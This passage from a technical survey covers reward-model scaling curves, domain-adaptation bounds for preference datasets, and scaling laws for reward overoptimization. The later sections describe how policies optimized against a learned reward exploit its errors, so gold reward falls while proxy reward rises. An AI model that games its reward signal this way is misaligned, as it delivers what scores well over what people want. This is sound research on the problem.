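| Formula fitted by Bai and colleagues | None; describes one dataset | 28% minus a logarithm | Adds one point of accuracy |

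### Telling a logarithm from a power law

Accuracy can't grow logarithmically forever. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the 2022 formula passes 100% at about 14 trillion pairs, and it would pass a Bayes accuracy of 84% at about 320 million. The natural alternative is A − c·n^(−s), where n is the number of pairs and accuracy approaches a ceiling A as n grows. The two formulas give nearly identical accuracies over the range of the original data.

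The table compares the formula's values for the 52-billion-parameter model with three curves that approach a ceiling. Each curve matches the formula's accuracy and slope at 30,000 pairs, so fixing the ceiling determines the exponent s.

| Pairs | Logarithm | Ceiling 73.1%, s = 0.5 | Ceiling 76%, s = 0.25 | Ceiling 84%, s = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 66.6% | 63.6% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| 10,000 | 68.4% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 68.3% |
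| 30,000 | 70.1% | 70.1% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| 100,000 | 71.9% | 71.4% | 71.6% | 71.8% |
| 1 million | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.6% | 74.5% |
| 10 million | 78.8% | 72.9% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| 100 million | 82.2% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 78.2% |

Between 10,000 and 100,000 training pairs, the curves differ by at most half a point, while a test set of 4,800 pairs (5% of the helpfulness data) has a margin of error of 1.3 points. Measurements in this range therefore can't show whether accuracy has a ceiling of 73%, a ceiling of 84%, or no ceiling. The curve with a 73.1% ceiling would be distinguishable at 3,000 training pairs, and the one with a 76% ceiling at about a million. Distinguishing the logarithm from the curve with the highest ceiling takes about 10 million training pairs from the same source. Testing all the models on the same test pairs would reduce the noise in the comparison.

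The 1/n rate from linear theory is easier to rule out. A 1/n curve with the same slope as the logarithmic formula at 30,000 pairs would give only 57% accuracy at 3,000 pairs, ten points below the formula's value. If the logarithmic formula roughly holds down to 3,000 pairs, measured accuracy improves much more slowly than linear Bradley–Terry theory predicts.

Published scores for models of different sizes have the same ambiguity. The four Skywork models built on Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, scored 65.3%, 67.6%, 69.5% and 70.6% on Chatbot Arena votes. A logarithm fits these scores within 0.2 points, with a gain of 4.8 points per tenfold increase in size, three times the 2022 figure. A power law with a ceiling of 76% also fits within 0.2 points. At 70 billion parameters, the logarithm predicts 75.3% and the power law 73.0%. At 700 billion, they predict 80.0% and 74.4%.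 The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for a larger reward model, but the four published scores can't determine which curve is right.

### Why larger models do better on the same data

Capacity bounds limit only the generalization gap, so they don't improve with network size. A larger network can also be more accurate because its weights can be set to order more pairs correctly.

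Reward models that Bai and colleagues trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, because the two datasets often favor opposite responses. A model trained on both has to tell from the conversation which standard applies. When the team weighted the harmlessness pairs ten times as heavily in training, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one, so the larger model was better able to satisfy both standards at once.

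Model size can also change whether more data helps. In the forum experiment, 15 million pairs did not help the smallest model on objective questions but helped the largest one on all of them. The 2022 formula adds separate terms for size and data, so it implies that doubling the dataset helps models of every size equally. That may hold within one dataset, but it did not hold in these tests of transfer to other data.

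Im and Li offer a geometric reason why model size might help. Concepts interfere less when their directions in the model's representation are nearly perpendicular, and a space with more dimensions has room for more such directions. This argument applies to the network's width, not its total number of parameters.

Pretraining probably matters more than geometry, since larger language models have learned more before they are trained on preference pairs. In linear theory, reaching an excess log-loss of 0.02 nats with 7,000 pairs requires a feature dimension d of at most 280. A network with 72 billion weights can meet this limit only if its pretrained representations already contain a few hundred features that linearly predict the reward. The theorem takes these features as given and doesn't address their origin or quality. A better language model would supply features that fit human preferences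 more closely, so it would have a lower loss with the same d and the same bound on excess loss.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining on the forum pairs before training on the smaller datasets. With 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, this pretraining raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes from 64.8% to 66.7%, higher than the same model reached with 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs and no forum data. Its accuracy on mathematics problems with known answers rose from 69.9% to 77.2%. With the 800,000-pair dataset, the gain on Chatbot Arena votes shrank to 0.8 points, as one would expect if forum votes and preference labels contain some of the same information.

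Taken literally, the formula gives a 100-billion-parameter model 55% accuracy after a single helpfulness pair. Any such head start would come from training that D does not count, including the comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia that the 2022 models trained on before the crowdworkers' choices.

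## Accuracy on a different preference dataset, and domain-adaptation bounds

Reward models usually lose accuracy on datasets they were not trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each model on the other two datasets in its group. On average, a model scored 5.2 points below one trained on the test dataset. The bounds in the previous sections don't cover this loss, because they assume training and test pairs come from the same distribution. Domain-adaptation theory bounds the error on a new dataset (the target) by the error on the training dataset (the source) plus two measures of how much the datasets differ.

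### New prompts, new responses and new rules

Two preference datasets can differ in their prompts, their responses, and how annotators choose between responses. Changing the prompts or the language model that writes the responses changes which pairs appear, but not the preference probability η of any given pair. Changing the annotators or their instructions changes η.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested reward models on changes in prompts and changes in responses separately. To change only the prompts, they trained reward models on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested them on news summaries judged by the same labelers. To change only the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts, had two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write new answers, and had GPT-4 label them under the original protocol.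 One version had already been trained on preferences, so its answers are a mild case of the shift caused by optimizing a policy.

Most pairs of datasets differ in all three ways at once. In the data that Le and colleagues used, HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Several people graded the HelpSteer3 responses, GPT-4 judged UltraFeedback, and Anthropic's crowdworkers made a single choice between two answers. Le and colleagues say their experiments can't separate these causes.

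Accuracy below 50% suggests that a reward model's preferences conflict with the benchmark's, because a model that merely finds the pairs unfamiliar should score about 50%. A 2-billion-parameter model that Lin and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored 37.7% on RewardBench's safety questions, so it systematically favoured the responses that the benchmark counts as worse. The same model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data, scored 74.1%.

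A change in the responses can also affect a reward model that relies on a shortcut as if the preference rule had changed. Wang and colleagues found that in one test set, Claude 3 Haiku's correct programming answers tended to be shorter than its incorrect ones. The correlation between length and correctness was −0.62 for Haiku and between −0.13 and 0.05 for the other three models. The definition of a correct program was the same throughout, but a reward model that scores long answers higher would do much worse on Haiku's. Wang and colleagues removed Haiku's programming pairs from their tests.

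### The bound and its three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result. Write err_S(f) and err_T(f) for the error rates of a reward model f on source and target pairs. For every f in the model class,

err_T(f) ≤ err_S(f) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The divergence d(S, T) depends only on the pairs, not on their labels. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) gives the definition

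d(S, T) = 2 × max over f, g of |P_S(f ≠ g) − P_T(f ≠ g)|,

where P_S(f ≠ g) is the share of source pairs that f and g order differently. The divergence is large if two reward models in the class order nearly all source pairs the same way but many target pairs differently. The joint error λ is the smallest value of err_S(g) + err_T(g) that any single model g can reach.

To prove the bound, let g be the model that attains λ. If f orders a target pair wrongly, then either g is also wrong or the two models differ, so err_T(f) ≤ err_T(g) + P_T(f ≠ g). By the definition of the divergence, P_T(f ≠ g) ≤ P_S(f ≠ g) + ½d. If f and g differ on a source pair, one of them is wrong, so P_S(f ≠ g) ≤ err_S(f) + err_S(g). Adding the three inequalities gives the bound.

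These are population quantities. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) proves a finite-sample version of a related bound, which adds six times the Rademacher complexity on the source and further terms for the target. For a network that can memorize its labels, that complexity is ½, so the source term alone is 3, or 300 percentage points.

### Identical pairs, different annotators

Suppose two groups of annotators judge the same pairs of responses, and their majorities disagree on 30% of the pairs. The inputs are identical, so the divergence is zero. On each disputed pair, any reward model is wrong by one group's standard, so λ is at least 0.30. A model that matches the first group's majority on every pair has an error of 30% against the second group's majority, which equals the bound, and more source data would not lower this error.

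Labels from individual annotators make the bound much looser. Suppose every pair in the example splits 75–25 within each group. The best model for the first group has a source error of 25% and a target error of 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 75, or 40%. The joint error is 0.7 × (25 + 25) + 0.3 × (25 + 75), or 65%, so the bound is 25 + 65, or 90%.

The bound is loose even without any shift. If source and target are the same, d is zero and λ is twice the lowest possible error, so the bound for the best possible model is three times its actual error. At 73% annotator agreement, the lowest possible error is between 16% and 27%, so the bound is between 48% and 81%. Measuring errors against the majority preference would remove this problem, but that would require repeated labels on both datasets.

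### Different pairs, good transfer

The divergence term has the opposite problem of being large when transfer is good. Suppose a classifier can tell source pairs from target pairs with 99% accuracy. For any reward model f, let g be the model that reverses the sign of f's rewards whenever the classifier identifies a pair as target. The two models disagree on 99% of target pairs and 1% of source pairs, so ½d is at least 0.98. A large language model can easily recognize a page of mathematics or a text in Korean, so ½d is probably close to 1 for most pairs of preference datasets, which would make the bound vacuous even before λ is added.

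Wang and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample to using the divergence to predict accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on one forum or one part of StackExchange. Each row is a test suite. One of them, RMB, was labeled mainly by GPT-4.

| Test suite | Quora | Reddit | All of StackExchange | Its mathematics section only | StackOverflow (programming) only | All other sections |
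|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 60.2% | 55.1% | 62.8% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Objective questions | 57.7% | 59.4% | 62.1% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| RMB | 66.1% | 59.5% | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| RewardBench | 69.0% | 77.0% | 84.4% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| RM-Bench | 60.9% | 60.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 74.9% | 72.3% |

A model trained only on answers about mathematics predicted the votes of Chatbot Arena users as well as one trained on all of StackExchange. It also beat the general-purpose reward model ArmoRM by 2.7 points on those votes, although ArmoRM did better on RewardBench. (The mathematics and StackOverflow columns have identical scores in two rows, which may be a copying error, but the other rows support the same conclusion.)

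Changing the topic within StackExchange changed accuracy by at most 3 points, while changing the forum changed it by up to 17. Mathematics is further from everyday conversation than Reddit is, so ranking these sources by input similarity would probably put them in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues conclude that members of one forum community vote consistently whatever the topic. A filtering experiment also suggests that differences in the labels matter. When the researchers discarded Quora pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes, the model trained on the remaining pairs improved on every benchmark. The same filter helped StackExchange noticeably only on objective questions. In a test across the three forums and HelpSteer2, the StackExchange model transferred best of the three forum models.

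Large divergences between datasets sometimes do come with large losses of accuracy. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models for answers about images on three datasets. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on each model's own dataset and 68.1% on the other two. On one dataset, POVID, the model scored 100% and a version that never saw the images scored 99.5%, so almost nothing in the training data favoured a model that checks answers against the image over one that only reads the text. The POVID model scored 47.8% in one of its tests on other data. Giving more weight to training pairs that a text-only model gets wrong raised the average on other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%.

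The divergence measures the worst such pair of models in the class, but training produces only one model. The StackExchange results suggest that training a pretrained network often produces one that transfers.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

The kind of reward model affects transfer even when accuracy on the source dataset is the same. Lin and colleagues compared ordinary, explicit reward models with the implicit ones that direct preference optimization (DPO) produces. They trained three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each on UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes or HH-RLHF, and tested them on the other two datasets and three more.

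Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, explicit reward models reached 76.6% accuracy on held-out data from the training set, and implicit ones reached 76.7%. On other datasets, explicit models averaged 66.3% and implicit models 63.5%, and the explicit model had the higher average in all nine combinations. Explicit models also did better in separate tests where only the prompts or only the responses were new. However, a 2-billion-parameter implicit model trained on Arena votes beat its explicit counterpart by about 1 point on two datasets.

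The two kinds of model have nearly the same source error, which is the first term of the bound. The other terms could differ because the two kinds define different hypothesis classes, but if both classes are rich enough to tell which dataset an example comes from, the divergence is near its maximum for both. The bound therefore can't explain the 2.8-point difference.

### What measured accuracies imply about the terms

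Le et al. and Lin et al. report accuracies, and Le et al. also report text lengths, but neither paper reports the divergence d or the joint error λ. The accuracies still give a lower bound on ½d + λ, because rearranging the domain-adaptation bound gives ½d + λ ≥ err_T(f) − err_S(f) for any trained model f. Swapping source and target changes neither d nor λ.

The harmlessness datasets used by Le and colleagues include PKU-SafeRLHF, which compares safer and less safe answers, and Anthropic's harmlessness data. A Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF had an error of 10.7% on that dataset and 35.1% on Anthropic's, so ½d + λ is at least 24.4%. A model trained on Anthropic's data had an error of 27.5% on its own dataset. Even with exact estimates of the terms, the bound on its PKU-SafeRLHF error would be at least 27.5 + 24.4, or about 52%, which is vacuous, while the measured error was 7.4%.

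Because d and λ are symmetric, the bound also makes the testable prediction that transfer between two datasets will be more accurate from the one with the lower source error. In the table, dataset A always has the higher accuracy on its own test set, so A → B should be more accurate than B → A. The first three rows use the explicit 2-billion-parameter models of Lin and colleagues, and the rest use the Llama models of Le and colleagues, trained on the datasets' original labels.

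| Dataset A (own accuracy) | Dataset B (own accuracy) | A → B | B → A | Prediction correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (77.7%) | HH-RLHF (70.4%) | 58.0% | 63.9% | No |
| Arena votes (74.1%) | HH-RLHF (70.4%) | 54.2% | 67.4% | No |
| UltraFeedback (77.7%) | Arena votes (74.1%) | 74.4% | 66.2% | Yes |
| HelpSteer3 (79.3%) | Anthropic Helpful (72.6%) | 61.0% | 67.8% | No |
| UltraFeedback (77.3%) | Anthropic Helpful (72.6%) | 64.7% | 71.5% | No |
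| HelpSteer3 (79.3%) | UltraFeedback (77.3%) | 73.5% | 71.3% | Yes |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (89.3%) | Anthropic Harmless (72.5%) | 64.9% | 92.6% | No |
| RAIL (91.1%) | Anthropic Harmless (72.5%) | 70.2% | 90.2% | No |
| RAIL (91.1%) | PKU-SafeRLHF (89.3%) | 96.5% | 81.2% | Yes |

The prediction is right in three cases out of nine, and the Qwen models that Le and colleagues trained on the same six datasets show exactly the same pattern. All six failures involve Anthropic's data, on which every model has low accuracy, probably because its labels are noisier. Noisy test labels lower the measured accuracy of any model, but noisy training labels partly average out. The bound reverses these effects by adding the source's label noise to the target error.

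Stopping the proof one step earlier avoids the mistake. For any model g,

err_T(f) ≤ err_T(g) + P_S(f ≠ g) + ½ d(S, T).

The inequality no longer includes the source labels, and P_S(f ≠ g) can be measured without annotators. The target's noise enters through err_T(g). The divergence is still too large for the inequality to guarantee anything, but without it, the other terms would rank the two transfer directions more sensibly.

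The joint error λ is easier to estimate from above, because any one model's summed errors on the two datasets are at least λ. Among the three Llama models in each group, the smallest sum is 60% for HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, 56% for UltraFeedback and Anthropic Helpful, and 47% for HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. For harmlessness, it is 37% for RAIL and Anthropic's data, 33% for PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's data, and 12% for RAIL and PKU-SafeRLHF. Ordering the six dataset pairs by these estimates gives almost the same ranking as ordering them by transfer error averaged over both directions, with two neighbouring pairs swapped. The agreement is partly circular, because the estimates include transfer errors. Training one model on both datasets would give a cleaner estimate.

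Such an estimate needs labels from the target dataset, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. A developer with 1,000 labelled target pairs can test the reward model on them directly, with a margin of error of 4.3 points, and doesn't need the divergence or the joint error.

The RAIL model beat the PKU-SafeRLHF model on PKU-SafeRLHF's own test set by 7 points, even though it had less than a third as many training pairs available. Noisy training labels or overfitting during the three passes through the data could explain this, but we can't tell which from the accuracies. The average loss from changing datasets was 5.2 points overall, but 8.4 in the helpfulness group, where no such reversal occurred, and 2.0 in the harmlessness group.

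### Wrong labels and changed datasets

Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small reward model labels the pairs that train a larger one. Their teacher had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and their student had 8 billion. On datasets it wasn't trained on, the plain student scored 6.4 points below a model trained on the target dataset's original labels. Training the student on the source dataset's original labels would still have left a gap of 5.2 points, so the teacher's mistakes account for only about 1.2 points.

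Their remedy penalizes moving the network's internal representation of each response away from the pretrained one. This cut the gap from 6.4 to 5.5 points and slightly raised accuracy on the source. Penalizing how far the weights move, which is the quantity in distance-based fine-tuning bounds, gave mixed results. With HelpSteer3 as the source, it did better than the representation penalty on UltraFeedback and much worse on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Neither penalty changes the rule that the source labels teach, so neither would close a gap caused by target labels that follow a different rule.

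### Training for domain invariance

Some methods try to shrink the divergence directly. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, which trains on labelled source pairs and unlabelled target text. Alongside the reward head, the network has a critic head that learns to score source text higher than target text. The underlying language model is trained to make its internal representations of the two datasets indistinguishable to the critic. Limiting how steeply the critic's scores can change makes the gap between its average source and target scores an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

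They measure error as the average of σ(r(worse) − r(better)), a smooth version of the error rate, and prove that

target error ≤ source error + ½ K W₁,

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance and K limits how fast the reward can change with its input. The bound has no λ because the theorem assumes a single true reward that holds on both datasets. That rules out new annotators with different tastes.

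As stated, the theorem also has a gap, because W₁ compares distributions of single responses, not pairs. Suppose one prompt has four responses whose true ranking from best to worst is A, B, C, D. The source compares A with B and C with D, and the target compares A with C and B with D. Both contain each response equally often, so W₁ is zero. A reward model that scores them 20, 10, 40 and 30 gets both source pairs right and both target pairs wrong. For the guarantee to hold, the distance would have to compare distributions of pairs.

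Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter model in four settings. The last column shows the average result of models trained on the target's own labels.

| Source → target | Trained on source only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal → informal forum text | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| 10 labelled safety pairs → full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
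| Short arguments → full essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

In the translation experiment, the researchers translated forum answers and kept the original votes. This guaranteed the same labeling rule in both languages, so λ added nothing beyond label noise. DIAL closed the whole gap to a model trained on target labels. In the essay experiment, DIAL closed about a seventh of the gap, and a simpler method that added a text-generation loss did slightly better, at 0.562. Grading a whole essay probably depends on qualities that short fragments don't have. If so, aligning the inputs could not teach the model the rule for grading essays.

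Matching the two distributions can even do harm. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) argues that features shared across domains are not enough to keep the target error low. The language model could learn to represent good target answers like bad source answers, and bad ones like good ones. The critic then couldn't distinguish the datasets, and source accuracy wouldn't change, but the reward model would rank every target pair in the wrong order. On these representations, the divergence is zero and λ is 1. The reversal wouldn't show up in DIAL's training loss because the target text has no labels.

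## Measured curves of gold reward when a learned reward is optimized

Optimizing a policy against a reward model shifts the test distribution toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Responses it overrates become more common as training goes on, so gold reward can fall while proxy reward still rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far optimization can go before this happens, and later studies still fit the paper's two curves.

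### A reward model in place of annotators

Tracing such a curve with human ratings would take a great many labels, because the differences between successive policies are small. Gao and colleagues therefore put a reward model in the annotators' place. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained for InstructGPT. A GPT-3 language model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to a broad mix of instructions. The response with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one. The team made 100,000 comparisons in this way, set 10,000 aside for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000. (Two smaller models stayed near chance accuracy, and the team left them out of the fits.)

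They then optimized the policy against each proxy by two methods. Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence from the starting policy of

K = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The other method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy's weights in small steps towards higher-scoring responses. Most runs had no penalty on K. The team shifted all rewards so that the starting policy averages zero and scaled gold rewards to unit variance, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting average.

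### Two laws and their peaks

With d = √K, the gold reward R approximately followed

best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficients α and β differ for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying alternatives on their data. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must fail for very small amounts of optimization. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes this but gave much worse predictions at large d.

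The slope of the best-of-N curve is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). A caption in the paper mislabels α/(2β) as the maximum score. The curve returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients but don't print the values, so this example uses the illustrative numbers α = 1 and β = 0.25. Gold reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, or K = 4 nats.

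| N | K (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Drawing 6 responses instead of 147 gives three quarters of the possible gain. The curve is so flat around the peak that choosing N five times too small or seven times too large reduces the gain by only about 5%.

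For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β × e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36. If β were 10% lower, the peak would move to 11.5 nats, 56% further, but its height would rise by only 12%. A small error in β therefore changes the recommended stopping point much more than it changes the predicted gain.

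### How the coefficients change with reward-model size

With 90,000 comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, roughly as the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every size, and only β varied. Under both methods β fell as the reward model grew, so larger reward models could be optimized further before gold reward began to fall. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because a β that falls logarithmically reaches zero at some finite size, where the formulas no longer have a peak.

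Proxy reward grew roughly linearly with d, but no formula predicted it well at large distances. The laws therefore predict gold reward better than they predict proxy reward, which is the score a developer can see during training.

### Too few comparisons, and the missing law for data

Training reward models on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but the coefficients α and β did not change smoothly with the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues don't explain why. It may be because they averaged the coefficients over reward models of different sizes, even though larger models improved faster with data, or because models trained on the smallest datasets learned almost nothing.

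Below about 2,000 comparisons, validation loss stayed close to 0.693, the loss from random guessing, regardless of reward model size. Averaged over sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes. One pass through 8,000 comparisons takes as many training steps as four passes through 2,000, but it reduced the loss to 0.655. The models therefore needed more distinct comparisons rather than more training steps. Even at a loss of 0.655, a calibrated model orders at most 64% of pairs correctly, compared with at most 56% at a loss of 0.686.

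Larger reward models did not pass the threshold noticeably earlier. Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other internal findings at OpenAI and may be an artifact of their setup.

### Validation loss as a guide to robustness

If validation loss determined how well a reward model withstands optimization, a bound on log-loss would also be informative about the optimized policy. Gao and colleagues tested this by training reward models with many combinations of size and data, then plotting each model's validation loss against the gold reward it produced at N = 1,000. They expected models with equal loss to do equally well, and they call the result weak evidence for this hypothesis.

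The comparison covers one method at one strength of optimization, 5.9 nats, and two curves can cross there and separate under stronger optimization. All the reward models came from the same family and learned from the same gold model. Later experiments with other training methods gave less favourable results.

### The test at N = 60,000

The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted gold rewards well in a new experiment with N up to 60,000. Empirical curve fits are rarely tested on data collected after the formula was chosen. However, drawing 60 times as many responses raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2, because K grows with the logarithm of N. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the curve to data at small distances and compared it with data at larger ones, but they had already used the full data to choose the formula.

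### What KL divergence leaves out

Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling, both to reach the same gold reward and to overoptimize, so a developer can't apply a safe KL value from one method to the other. The two methods' gold reward curves looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

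Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't raise the gold reward reached at a given K. With the penalty, training settled at a smaller K, much as it would with early stopping, and the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

They also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same K for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. A comparison of only two sizes could easily miss a trend.

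The law for reinforcement learning also predicts the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimization. If each of k stages covers a distance d/k with the same α and β, the final gold reward rises by βd ln k. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, splitting the distance of 2.72 into two stages would raise the gold reward from 1.36 to 2.30. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

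### Direct alignment methods

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model for the policy to optimize against, but gold reward still rises and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's log-loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They ran each method at seven strengths of KL penalty and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset.

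Win rates rose and then fell as K grew, under all three methods. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate began to fall almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. With weak penalties, most runs did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data, so their decline can't come from seeing the same pairs repeatedly.

The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in K. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-N law plus a constant, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The data therefore confirm that the win rate rises and then falls, but they don't settle which of the two laws is better.

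For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward model's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relation to the policy's win rate. For IPO, the relation was weakly positive but disappeared among models of the same size.

### More accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a case in which the ranking by accuracy usually reversed. Their generative reward models judge pairs of stories. An answer-only judge names the better story immediately, and a thinking judge reasons in text first. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, then used its labels to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller judges then trained policies through online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs for the judge to label.

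Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, which converts pairwise wins into ratings. The uncertainty interval excluded zero in five of the eight settings, though it did not account for variation between training runs. In a separate experiment, training with a thinking judge saved partway through its own training (79.2% accuracy) produced a better policy than training with its final version (82.3%).

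The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The gold judge was answer-only and may share preferences with judges of the same format. A different, larger model judged 80 pairs of outputs and preferred the answer-only policies in 42, close to the 40 expected by chance.

Larger judges helped even when they were bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the answer-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1488 to 1719. With thinking judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. Gao and colleagues found no such difference between policy sizes, but they measured the peak's position in KL divergence, whereas Raychev and colleagues measured it in training steps.

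### Newer models, noisy labels and human ratings

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-N experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. N went up to 8,192, or 8 nats of KL divergence. The highest gold reward at any N grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That curve fitted the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with an R² of 0.99.

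The fit shows no sign of a threshold at 2,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues spaced ten datasets evenly along their curve, so about three of them had 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If the proxy had learned nothing from those three, R² would have been about 0.97. But each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts.

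They also replaced the deterministic labels with random draws from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The same curve still fit the peaks, though slightly less well (R² of 0.95 for the smallest proxy).

The closest work to a curve for human judgments covers only the start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and gave more weight to those with high proxy scores. For small K, the average human rating should change by A√K + BK, which is the best-of-N law with α = A and β = −B.

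They estimated A and B on 30% of the items and predicted the curve on the rest. Including B gave a smaller error than using A alone. But they checked the predictions only up to K = 0.10 nats, and K is 0.19 nats for best-of-N sampling with N = 2. They also reweighted a fixed set of items, so the test included no new responses. When they trained a policy with DPO and scored it with another reward model, the gain was about half of what reweighting gave at the same K.

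### The limits of a model as gold standard

The labels in the 2022 experiment are deterministic, so there is no annotator disagreement and Bayes accuracy is 100%. Gao and colleagues tried sampling the labels at random but found the results noisier. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the noise doesn't change the general trend, although their labels also came from a model.

Gold and proxy models may also make the same mistakes. In the 2022 study, both used the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues cite correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to people. If a policy exploits an error both models share, gold reward keeps rising while human approval falls. Like a proxy, a gold model can also become unreliable on the unusual responses that heavy optimization produces.

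One prompt in the paper's appendix is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With N = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With N = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With N = 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's.

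Raychev and colleagues found a defect that didn't show up in their gold ratings. In one setting, where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated checkpoint under the answer-only judge opened with the same line.

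## Why low average error does not bound the loss after optimization

A held-out test averages a reward model's errors over the responses in the dataset. Optimization favours responses that the model overrates, even if they were rare in the data, so optimizing against a model with good held-out accuracy can still lower the policy's gold reward.

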